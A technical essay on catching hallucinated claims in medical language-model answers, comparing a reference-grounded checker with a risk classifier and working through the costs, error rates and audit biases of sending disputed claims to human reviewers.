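GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers with the faithfulness prompt and only 15% with the factual prompt, but it missed 43 more hallucinations with the factual prompt. The increase was much larger for Llama 3 8B, which missed 65% of the hallucinations with the factual prompt. When the reference doesn't mention a detail, a judge using this prompt presumably has to rely on what it learned in training. It is then no longer purely a reference-grounded checker, and its mistakes may overlap more with the classifier's.

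The references in this test were short answers, so almost any elaboration went beyond them. A drug label or trial summary would support more of the true claims, and the two standards would probably give more similar results. Valjakka and colleagues also accept faithfulness as the right target for tasks such as summarising a document, where adding even a true claim can be a fault.

Some systems treat missing support as evidence that a claim is false. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) lets a checker refute a claim if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. This is reasonable if a true claim would almost certainly appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is silent on half of all false claims. If it is also silent on 2% of true claims, silence has a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of falsehood, but if it is silent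 on 30% of them, the ratio is 1.7. A complete, current list of approved drugs might come close to the first case. A trial summary that lists only the most frequent side effects is more like the second, so a side effect's absence from it is weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause it.

### Supported and contradicted at once

None of CHECK's five rules covers its fourth verdict, judgment error. Judgment errors were rare with curated summaries, but still more than twice as common as hallucinations.

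The cause of these cases is unclear. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues blame the database in one place and the judge in another, and in their supplement they use "error" for evaluations that the judge couldn't complete. Each question in the main experiment concerned a single trial, so two independent sources could hardly have conflicted. Either the trial's summary contradicted itself or the judge made a mistake.

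A hospital's reference would contain many documents, and some would conflict. The 2021 sotorasib label supports the claim that the drug is approved only for lung cancer, while the 2025 approval notice contradicts it. This conflict is easy to resolve because the notice is newer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to return the verdict "conflicting" only when passages disagree about the same assertion and no correction, later date or difference in subject resolves the disagreement. *CoVer* (2026) separates conflicts between documents about one fact from mixed verdicts on the parts of a compound claim. For example, "sotorasib targets KRAS G12D and patients take it by mouth" is half right even if all the sources agree.

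To find the cause, a system could require the judge to quote the passage behind each of its two answers.

| What the quotations show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One of them doesn't bear on the claim, or the judge misread it | Judge's inconsistency | Have a different model judge the claim again |
| They concern different parts of the claim | Compound claim | Split the claim and check each part |
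| They differ in date, patients or dose | Conflict that the context resolves | Use the passage that applies and correct or date the other |
| They disagree about the same fact and nothing resolves it | Unresolved conflict | Show both passages and escalate |

The classifier shouldn't settle an unresolved conflict. Its score depends on what its models learned in training, so it may favour the older or more widely copied source. If the judge was merely inconsistent, the score can help rank the claim for review, as it does when the reference is silent.

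CHECK asks separately about support and contradiction, which may help here because a single verdict often hides conflicts in the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models claims with all the relevant evidence, including 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting. The models chose one side on 21% to 48% of those, despite instructions not to. An earlier panel of three models had rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence for that claim included a general refutation and a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease.

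Xu then asked the models in a fresh context whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and their verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed Xu's validity check for this test.

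More searching can't fix these errors, because the judge already had both sides. A confidence threshold doesn't help much either, because the earlier panel's average confidence was above 0.85 in 24 of the 28 cases where it wrongly chose a side. Majority voting sometimes made matters worse. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, two models outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side. Letting any one model report a conflict raised the share of conflicts identified from 77% to 89%, but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

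These rates depend on labels that Xu didn't independently validate, and the boundary between conflicting, insufficient and contradictory evidence is often unclear. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two language models reviewed a sample of apparent fact-checking errors, and both classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

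## Choosing what goes to human review, and what it costs

CHECK's rule sends every disagreement and every coverage gap to a human reviewer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the reviewer's time costs and how much harm a wrong decision would do, but the rule includes neither factor.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *M* the cost of accepting a false claim, *R* the cost of rejecting a true one, and *r* the cost of a review. Accepting the claim costs *pM* on average and rejecting it costs (1 − *p*)*R*. A reviewer who is always right costs *r* whatever the claim turns out to be. Reviewing is cheaper than accepting if *p* is above *r*/*M*, and cheaper than rejecting if *p* is below 1 − *r*/*R*, so a review is worth its price when

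*r*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*R*

The system should accept claims below this range and reject claims above it. If *r* is more than *MR*/(*M* + *R*), the range is empty and no claim is worth reviewing. In 1957 C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters. His machine could decline to name a character for a fixed penalty, which statisticians still call the reject option.

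Suppose *M* is 100 and *R* is 5 in the invented population with independent errors. A review is then never worth more than 4.76. The table shows the average cost per claim of accepting and of rejecting each group, and the cheapest action at two prices of review.

| Verdicts | Claims | Share false | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cheapest if *r* = 2 | Cheapest if *r* = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
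| Both flag | 725 | 94% | 93.8 | 0.3 | Reject | Reject |
| Only the checker flags | 575 | 30% | 29.6 | 3.5 | Review | Reject |
| Only the classifier flags | 975 | 12% | 12.3 | 4.4 | Review | Review |
| Neither flags | 7,725 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 5.0 | Accept | Accept |

If a review costs 2, people should review all 1,550 disagreements, as CHECK's rule requires, at a total cost of 3,100. If a review costs 4, the range narrows to between 4% and 20%. Rejecting a claim that only the checker flags costs 3.5, which is less than reviewing it, so the system should reject all 575 of these claims and send only the other 975 to people.

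The riskier group gets no review because review is most valuable when neither automatic decision is safe. With these costs, rejecting claims that are each 30% likely to be false is a fairly cheap default, although it hides 405 true claims.

When the checker accepts a claim and a review costs 4, a claim with a very high classifier score has a 30% chance of being false, so the system should reject it without review. A claim with a merely high score has a 6% chance of being false and should go to a person. If the review queue started with the highest scores, reviewers would spend their time on claims that the system could have rejected by itself.

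The rule can also send claims to review when the detectors agree. In the overlapping version of the population, 1.1% of the claims that both detectors accept are false, as are 77% of those that both flag. If a review costs 1, the review range runs from 1% to 80% and includes every group, so the cheapest policy is to review all 10,000 claims by hand. If the errors are independent, the cheapest policy at that price is to review only the claims on which the detectors disagree.

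### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. If a reviewer misjudges a share *e* of claims, true and false alike, a review costs

*r* + *e*[*pM* + (1 − *p*)*R*]

With an error rate of 5% and *r* at 4, reviewing a claim that only the classifier flags costs 4.8, and rejecting it costs 4.4. Review no longer reduces the cost for any group, and the cheapest policy is the either-flag rule without human review.

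Even at a price of 2, reviewers' 5% error rate changes one decision. Reviewing a claim that only the checker flags now costs 3.7, while rejecting it costs 3.5. Review is the better choice for these claims only if reviewers are wrong less than 4.6% of the time, compared with up to 14% for claims that only the classifier flags. Escalating every disagreement is therefore right only for some combinations of review price and reviewer error rate, and a hospital would have to estimate both before adopting that policy.

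### When there are more claims than minutes

A department usually has a fixed number of reviewing hours, not an unlimited supply at a fixed price. It should then spend them where each minute prevents the most harm. If the hours are already paid for and the reviewers are always right, the expected loss that a review avoids per minute is

min[*pM*, (1 − *p*)*R*] / *t*

where *t* is the time the review takes. If all reviews take equally long, claims that only the classifier flags should come first, because each one avoids a loss of 4.4 instead of 3.5.

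Different reviewing times can reverse this order. Suppose a claim flagged only by the checker takes one minute to review, because the contradicting passage is already on the screen, and a claim flagged only by the classifier takes three, because the reviewer has to find an independent source. In 600 minutes, a team that starts with the checker's flags can review all 575 of them and eight of the classifier's, avoiding a loss of about 2,060. If it starts with the classifier's flags, it reviews 200 claims and avoids a loss of about 880.

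Since claims arrive throughout the day, the team can't sort them all in the morning. It can instead use the previous weeks' claims to set the day's cut-off at the value per minute above which reviews would fill the available hours. Claims below the cut-off get their automatic decision. A team with fewer hours should set a higher cut-off.

This order assumes that the system rejects whatever nobody reviews. If it shows those claims to users instead, the loss avoided is *pM*, and riskier claims move back to the front. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied this second situation, in which every unreviewed answer reaches a user. They argue that a queue should also consider whether a reviewer can repair the mistake, and they rank answers by

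risk × repairability × impact / review cost

The test used 720 answers built from financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. A queue ordered by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, and one ordered by the fuller formula caught 144, the maximum possible. But about 102 of the errors caught with the fuller formula had a definite correction in the evidence, such as a number in a table, compared with about 43 of those caught by risk alone.

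That result follows partly from how Park and colleagues designed the test. They assigned repairability scores by type of error, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for an overstated scope, and their main measure gives credit only for errors with a definite correction. In one detailed run, their queue left all 60 overstated scopes unreviewed. Severity-weighted exposure rose, because the easily repaired errors were the ones they had rated least serious. A medical reviewer can also prevent harm by removing a false claim without knowing the right answer, but the measure gives no credit for that. The formula is most useful where users need a corrected answer rather than a deletion.

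Better risk scores also help, but reviewing only a small share of answers limits how much. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used questions about company filings to test a probe trained on a model's hidden states to rank answers for review. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as riskiest caught 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for a trained combination of output signals, 37% for the model's own assessment of its answers, and an expected 20% for random selection.

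The model was wrong on about 30% of the questions, so 1,000 answers would contain about 300 errors, and 200 reviews could catch at most two-thirds of them. If reviewers used the probe's ranking to choose those 200 answers, they would catch about 135 errors and miss about 165. The probe is also less accurate on a different set of financial questions, so a developer would probably have to retrain it for each task.

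### The cost of waiting

A claim sent to human review also delays the claims behind it in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its escalation rule. For each query, the system either gives the language model's answer or defers to an expert, who is always right. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review, plus 0.03 per round for each waiting query. The experts have a 35% chance of clearing one query each round.

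Without the waiting cost, deferral would pay whenever the answer had more than a 25% chance of being wrong. For the last query of a session, when there are no later arrivals to delay, their formulas imply these thresholds:

| Queries already waiting | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 7 | 91% |

The threshold never drops below 31%, because deferring one query can also delay later ones in the session. The same answer may therefore be worth reviewing in a quiet hour but not in a busy one.

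Their system has no option to withhold an answer. A medical system would need one so that, when the review queue is long, it could withhold a doubtful dose instead of showing it unreviewed. It should also drop a claim from the queue once the doctor has made the decision that depended on it, unless someone still needs the verdict to correct a record or warn a patient.

### Learning which claims to defer

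The cost rule above uses one error rate for all reviews. Learned deferral instead estimates, for each claim, whether a person would do better than the machine. For example, a hospital pharmacist might almost always be right about doses but be much less reliable about tumour genetics, so a learned rule would send the pharmacist a doubtful dose more readily than an equally doubtful mutation. Learning such a rule requires past claims that have both the pharmacist's verdict and a more trustworthy answer to compare it with.

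Early methods, from 2018 and 2020, trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. Later methods keep the predictor fixed and learn only when to defer, which suits a hospital that buys its language model. Both kinds usually learn from a fixed set of labelled examples.

Saketos and colleagues' system learns while it runs, but it gets a correctness label for an answer only if it defers the answer, and only after an expert has reviewed it. Suppose the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level all happen to be correct. A rule that uses their average accuracy will stop deferring answers at that level, and then it gets no more labels that could show the estimate was too high. KL-PBD, the system's algorithm, instead uses the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the labels so far, so it defers more at the start and less as labels accumulate.

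They tested the method in simulations of 100,000 queries, measuring confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When all 20 samples agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 68%. A rule that treated the share of agreeing samples as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of KL-PBD. Excess cost here means cost above that of a policy that knows the true accuracies. On mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, the simple rule was competitive. Developers who have already checked that the scores are calibrated on their own task gain much less from learning during use.

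### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods set the escalation threshold so that the error rate among the automatic verdicts stays below a chosen limit. The developer applies a strict confidence threshold to a calibration set of labelled cases and counts the errors among the cases that pass. The observed error rate may be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper bound that would exceed the true rate in, say, 95% of calibration sets. The developer then loosens the threshold step by step while this bound stays below the limit. Cases that don't pass the final threshold go to a stronger model or a person.

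Under this bound, a developer needs 299 labelled cases above the threshold, all with correct verdicts, to establish with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted verdicts are wrong. If one of the verdicts is wrong, the developer needs 473 cases.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this procedure to language models that choose the better of two responses. A cheap model judges each pair first, and a more expensive one is used only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human preferences, the system decided 56% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. They had set the procedure to meet the target at least 90% of the time. On pairs of chatbot responses, with a target of 80%, it decided 78% of the pairs at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for every pair. The models are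 old now, but later work still builds on the method.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a successor, adds a learned measure of confidence but doesn't always meet its target of 85% agreement. With one sequence of three models, it met the target in 95%, 93%, 79% and 52% of runs on the four datasets. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because the guarantee concerns the true rate of agreement and each run measures it on a finite test set. Even so, a user who expected the target to hold nearly always would be disappointed on the last dataset. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach from two responses to several by first reducing them to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer.

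*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the method to factual questions rather than preferences, in an order that resembles a classifier followed by a checker. A language model first judges an answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The table shows how many of Llama 3.1 70B's answers the system settled with Qwen3-14B as judge.

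| Tolerated share of wrong verdicts | TriviaQA answers settled | Natural Questions answers settled |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 5% |
| 15% | 85% | 23% |
| 20% | 100% | 51% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% |

At a tolerance of 20%, the judge settled 51% of the Natural Questions answers when it could search, but only 12% from memory alone. Average error rates stayed at or below the tolerance in every configuration. This was still true on two datasets when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got many different pages.

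The limits are far too loose for medicine. With *M* at 100 and a review cost of 2, the system should accept a claim only if its chance of being false is below 2%. Even at a tolerance of 5%, this judge would send 88% of the TriviaQA answers and all the Natural Questions answers to human review. A stronger judge would probably need to send fewer, but the number needing review rises steeply as the tolerance falls.

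The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all automatic verdicts. A system could keep its overall error rate at 2% while misjudging 10% of claims about doses, if those were a small share of all its claims. Rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one count as equal errors, although the second costs 20 times as much in the example above. The guarantee applies only while new questions resemble the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues' basic proof also assumes that the developer fixed the two thresholds beforehand, but their main method searches many pairs for the best one. They report a stricter version that corrects for this search.

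### Two detectors and two workloads

The choice of detector can change the amount of human work more than the choice of threshold. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, which they define as statements about a paper that are wrong or that the paper doesn't support. Most of their data is synthetic, but two experts also read 1,161 real reviews of conference papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20.

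| Detector | Peer reviews flagged | Hallucinated ones found | False-alarm rate | Flags per one found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 272 | 20 of 20 | 22.1% | 13.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained for the task | 396 | 20 of 20 | 33.0% | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained for the task | 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.3% | 1.2 |

The trained Qwen model flags 272 peer reviews for a person to examine. Opus flags 20 but misses three hallucinations. Finding those three takes 252 more readings, or 84 each, so the longer list is worth reading only if missing a hallucination costs more than 84 times as much as examining a flagged review. If the cost of a miss, *M*, is 100, the longer list is worth reading when each reading costs 1 but not when it costs 2.

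The difference in workload is clear, but the difference in sensitivity is uncertain because there were only 20 hallucinated reviews. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 100% for the trained model and from 62% to 97% for Opus. Some of the 252 apparent false alarms could be errors that the experts overlooked. But when experts separately checked 200 passages that the trained detector had flagged, they confirmed 11 as hallucinations, which suggests that most of its flags are false alarms.

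Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector to narrow the pool and a person or a frontier model to make the final decision. If Opus gave the same verdicts on the 272 flagged reviews as it did on the full set, narrowing the pool would save computing, but Opus would still miss the same three hallucinations. Only a human reader could find those three, and that person would have to read all 272 reviews, or at least the 255 that Opus hadn't flagged correctly.

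### What a review costs

Few published studies measure what it costs to check a single claim, and most studies of escalation assume a figure. Saketos and colleagues set the cost of a check at a quarter of the cost of a wrong answer, Park and colleagues give every answer the same cost in their main tests, and Badshah and colleagues don't include human reviewers in their experiments. These studies are useful for comparing policies, but a hospital couldn't use them to estimate how many reviewers it would need.

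The nearest estimate is for a different task, reviewing research proposals. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the labour cost of one expert review at $54.90, based on salary and reviewing time. Having a language model compare two proposals cost $0.0046. Ranking proposals takes many comparisons, which narrows the gap, but human reviewers still cost 346 to 823 times as much for a typical round of 30 to 70 proposals. A proposal takes much longer to assess than one claim about a drug, so the $54.90 is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a claim.

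If an expert earning $90 an hour takes two minutes to check a claim, each review costs $3. Reviewing all 1,550 disagreements would then take about 52 hours and cost $4,650. At this price, the earlier example with *r* at 2 would correspond to a cost of $150 for accepting a false claim and $7.50 for rejecting a true one.

A wrong dose can do far more than $150 of harm. If accepting one costs $10,000, review becomes worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 0.03%. In the invented population, about 0.4% of the claims that both detectors accept are false, so at that cost an expert should check every dose claim that both accept. Crowd workers might charge less, but under the rule they would be the better choice only if their lower price made up for any additional mistakes. When only the classifier flags a claim, with *M* at 100 and *R* at 5, each extra percentage point of reviewer error adds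 0.17 to the cost of a review.

### More computation before a person

Computing is much cheaper than expert time, so a system can first use more computing on doubtful answers. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues did this with the MedQA exam. GPT-4o answered each question with step-by-step reasoning, and CHECK's classifier ranked the answers by risk. For the riskiest 40%, GPT-4o reasoned through the question 12 times and the system took the majority answer.

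| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,273 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, direct answers | 87.7% | 1,116 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.9% | 1,157 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with 12 runs on the riskiest 40% | 92.1% | 1,172 |

The paper's abstract credits CHECK with an improvement of five percentage points. But the total gain is 4.4 points, and 3.2 of them came from step-by-step reasoning, which didn't use the classifier. The reruns added 15 correct answers in about 6,100 runs, or roughly 400 runs per additional correct answer. The published comparison doesn't include GPT-4o reruns of a random 40% of the questions, or of all of them, so it doesn't show how much the classifier's ranking contributed. The ranking probably saved computing, since nearly all the answers it rated safest were already correct.

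Even so, 400 model runs may cost less than an expert's time. The larger problem is that reruns can't correct errors a model makes consistently. After the reruns, 101 answers were still wrong.

Asking a different model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases on which a cheaper decision model had been confidently wrong. At least 242 of their 252 verdicts gave the same wrong answer, and taking the median of the three verdicts for each case corrected at most two. The task was grading text against a rubric, where the human labels may be disputable, so these results could overstate how often models share factual errors.

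It is still a good reason to test an automatic step before letting it shorten the queue. A developer can run the step on disputed claims that people have already judged, and count both the false claims it clears and the reviews it saves. With *M* at 100 and *r* at 2, each false claim it clears cancels the savings from 50 avoided reviews.

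## What reviewers' verdicts are worth and how they feed back

The cost examples assumed that reviewers misjudge 5% of claims, and even then some reviews cost more than they saved. The few published measurements suggest that the real error rate is higher.

### How often reviewers are right

To build the long-answer dataset for FRANQ, Fadeeva and colleagues first had a version of GPT-4o with web search label every claim as true, false or unverifiable. On a random sample, about 90% of its "true" labels matched human judgment, but only about 40% of its other labels did. People therefore rechecked every claim the model had marked false or unverifiable. For Llama 3B's answers, the recheck raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%.

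Six student volunteers each spent about three hours rechecking claims. Together they reviewed 359 claims from Llama 3B and 240 from Falcon 3B, an average of 1.8 minutes per claim if those claims took up all their time. That is close to the two minutes assumed in the cost example, although a claim about a cancer drug may take longer.

Two annotators also labelled the same 100 claims independently and agreed on the truth of 87% of them. Fadeeva and colleagues call this strong agreement, but most of the claims are true, so two people who nearly always answered "true" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

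*κ* = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance))

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would give 71% agreement. The annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether the retrieved passages supported a claim, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.59, because chance agreement was lower.

If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate on a yes/no question, 87% agreement means each is wrong about 7% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are wrong more often than that, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. In the cost example with a review price of 2, a 7% error rate is low enough to justify reviewing claims that only the classifier flags, but too high for claims that only the checker flags.

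Two reviewers can also reach similar totals without agreeing on individual claims. If one reviewer confirms 32 of a system's 60 flags and the other confirms 30, they could agree on as few as two of the confirmed flags. Even if both reviewers confirmed every claim in a sample of 60 that the system had accepted, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6% among accepted claims.

### What 291 disagreements turned out to be

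A customer-support study shows how often people are the ones at fault when they disagree with an automatic judge. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared a GPT-5.5 judge with a company's quality-control staff on 1,025 chatbot answers. Between three and five people reviewed each answer, and it counted as flagged if at least one of them found an error. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

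| | Staff flagged | Staff accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge flagged | 523 | 107 |
| Judge accepted | 184 | 211 |

The researchers then went through all 291 disagreements by hand.

| What they found | Answers |
|---|---:|
| A real error that the judge had missed | 103 |
| A staff flag caused by currency symbols that the annotation software had garbled | 70 |
| An unsupported addition that the staff's standard treats as harmless | 67 |
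| A missing piece of required information that the staff had overlooked | 40 |
| Something else | 11 |

The staff's labels were wrong in 110 cases and the judge was wrong in 103, so always accepting the staff's labels would have been wrong more than a third of the time. In another 67 cases, who was right depended on the definition of an error. The staff could also look up full customer records, while the judge had only what the chatbot had retrieved.

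Correcting the 110 labels raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.62. The team that had calibrated the judge made the corrections, all of which favoured the judge. The audit left out the 211 answers that both sides had accepted, so it couldn't reveal errors that both had missed.

Agreement could also be misleading. The researchers reexamined 124 answers that both the staff and the judge had flagged and where the judge had reported only broken response rules. The two had flagged the same problem in just 32 of them, though a record of verdicts alone would show agreement on all 124. In another 69, the judge had found a real violation that the staff had missed, while the staff had flagged a garbled currency symbol.

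### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention. It also cites a 2012 review of mainly clinical systems, which found that relying too heavily on automated advice can lead people to adopt incorrect judgments.

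This bias is especially harmful in a queue of disputed claims, because the checker's verdict is often wrong there. In the invented population with independent errors, the checker alone flags 575 claims, of which 405 are true. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of the 575 makes about 29 mistakes. If the same reviewer accepts the checker's verdict on one claim in five without looking, the number rises to about 104, an error rate of 18%.

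Recent experiments on people are scarce. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave crowdworkers a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task and found that their labels shifted towards the model's, an effect called anchoring. The study leaves open whether experts would be less affected. The effect could also be much smaller for a pharmacist checking a dose, because a medical fact has a firmer answer than a subjective label.

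Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, offer indirect evidence from a task closer to fact-checking. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in news summaries from two human-labeled datasets. When the models and the human label didn't all agree, two of the researchers decided the case. They worked separately at first and agreed on 88% of 41 conflicts in one dataset and 83% of 100 in the other, but both could see the original label and each model's reasoning before deciding.

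When both models contradicted the dataset, the adjudicators usually sided with the models. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the two datasets together:

| Both models' verdict | Conflicts with the dataset's label | Adjudicators sided with the models |
|---|---:|---:|
| The summary contains an unsupported statement | 44 | 43 |
| The summary is consistent with the article | 40 | 27 |

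When the model flagged a summary, it quoted the exact words it considered unsupported, but it had no such words to quote when it accepted one. The adjudicators may have followed the flags because the quoted words made real errors easy to see, or because a specific accusation is persuasive in itself. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the models' reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators. Separating the two explanations would have required another group of adjudicators who saw only the article and the summary.

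Their tie-breaking rule gave the models even more influence. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided, and three of those votes came from the two models and the original label.

Replacing the person with another AI system doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judgments of the same material with and without information such as an earlier score, so researchers can count the errors that the information induces. A hospital could adapt this design for its own reviewers.

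### A form for the reviewer

The simplest protection is to record a verdict before showing the reviewer any scores. A workable form could follow this order:

| Step | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim, with the question and the sentences around it | Restores context lost when the system split the answer |
| 2 | The passage, with its source, its date and a link to the full document | Lets the reviewer notice an outdated or irrelevant passage |
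| 3 | First verdict: true, false or undecidable | Records a judgment that the scores can't have influenced |
| 4 | The detectors' verdicts and scores | May alert the reviewer to a missed detail |
| 5 | Final verdict, with a reason for any change | Shows whether the scores helped or misled |
| 6 | A cause code and the evidence used | Sends the problem to someone who can fix it |

The passage can also bias the reviewer, because the checker's search selected it. For example, sotorasib with panitumumab is an approved treatment for colorectal cancer, but the form might show only sotorasib's 2021 label, which predates that approval. A reviewer who trusts the label will reject the true claim, so the instructions should require reviewers to check the current source whenever a fact can change.

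If the queue contains only disputed claims, the reviewer knows that one detector has flagged each of them. Mixing in claims on which the detectors agree would hide this. The system needs reviews of those claims anyway, to find hallucinations that both detectors missed.

Letting reviewers mark a claim "undecidable" keeps forced guesses out of the labels. FRANQ's annotators had a similar option for claims they couldn't settle from the available sources, or that were too ambiguous, subjective or dependent on missing context to judge. They used it for 3% to 6% of claims, depending on the model. An undecidable claim shouldn't count as true or false in later training.

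The cause codes should describe what a reviewer can observe. CHECK's three causes of hallucination don't qualify, because a doctor can't see a model's probabilities or its training data. "Wrong passage", "judge misread the passage", "outdated reference" and "reference silent" are easier to assign, and each suggests a repair. Stoianov and colleagues sorted problems this way when they checked old replies by human support staff. Of about 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 lacked customer data, 580 lacked a document and 480 lacked a rule about service. The first group went to software developers and the second to content editors.

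Given the garbled currency symbols, someone should also check before the reviews begin that reviewers see the same text that the user received.

### Why reviewing only disputes makes detectors look good

If people have reviewed only the cases where the detectors disagreed, anyone who uses those verdicts to measure the detectors usually assumes, without checking, that the detectors were right whenever they agreed.

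In the invented population with independent errors, that assumption counts all 725 claims that both detectors flag as false. Perfect reviewers find another 170 false claims among those that only the checker flags and 120 among those that only the classifier flags, for an apparent total of 1,015 false claims. The checker flags 895 of these, so its apparent sensitivity is 88%. Its actual sensitivity is 85%, because 45 of the 725 claims are true and both detectors miss 30 false ones.

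With overlapping errors, the distortion is much larger.

| | True value | Apparent value, independent errors | Apparent value, overlapping errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checker's sensitivity | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Checker's false-alarm rate | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Classifier's false-alarm rate | 10% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Joint misses | 30 or 90 | 0 | 0 |

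The more mistakes the detectors share, the more accurate they both appear. Better reviewers wouldn't fix this, since this calculation already assumes every human verdict is correct.

The same bias occurs in discrepant analysis, in which a laboratory compares a new medical test with an established one, retests only the samples on which the two tests disagree, and treats the other results as correct. The method became common in the 1990s for evaluating DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia, and statisticians criticised it for making the new tests look more accurate than they were.

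Two of the annotation studies have the same weakness. In the smaller dataset, Atasoy and colleagues relabelled the 41 summaries on which the original annotators, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini conflicted, but kept the labels of the 194 on which they all agreed. Gemini's measured accuracy rose from 88% to 96%. The original labels may well have underestimated its accuracy, but the new figure can't count any error that Gemini shared with both GPT-5 Mini and the annotators.

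In FRANQ's dataset, the unreviewed labels could matter even more. About 1,420 of Llama 3B's 1,782 claims kept the model's "true" label without a human check. If 10% of those labels were wrong, as the sample suggests, about 140 claims are wrongly marked true, while only about 100 are labeled "false". The sample was small, and some of the 140 would be unverifiable rather than false, but a detector would lose points for correctly flagging the false ones.

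### Auditing the claims on which the detectors agree

The remedy is to review a random sample of the claims on which the checker and the classifier agree, and to weight the results. If *N* claims share the same pair of verdicts and reviewers find *f* false ones in a random sample of *n*, an estimated *N* × *f*/*n* of those claims are false. Adding the estimates for all four pairs of verdicts gives the estimated total number of false claims.

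Suppose that a hospital with independent detectors reviews all 1,550 disagreements, 100 of the 725 claims that both detectors flag, and 300 of the 7,725 that both accept. On average, the last sample will contain about one joint miss. If the reviewers find 94 false claims in the sample of 100 and one in the sample of 300, the estimates are:

| Verdicts | Calculation | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---:|
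| Both flag | 725 × 94/100 | 682 |
| Only the checker flags | All reviewed | 170 |
| Only the classifier flags | All reviewed | 120 |
| Neither flags | 7,725 × 1/300 | 26 |
| Total | | 997 |

The checker flagged an estimated 851 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 85%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on how many joint misses happen to be in the sample. It would be 88% with none, which has about a 30% chance of happening, and 81% with three.

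If the errors overlap, 300 audited claims would contain about three joint misses instead of one, which is too small a difference to show whether they overlap. Finding one joint miss in 300 claims is compatible with anything from one to about 140 in the whole group, and finding three is compatible with about 16 to 230. Auditing 3,000 claims would show a clear difference, with about 34 joint misses if the errors overlap and about 12 if they don't, but it would take 100 hours at two minutes per claim.

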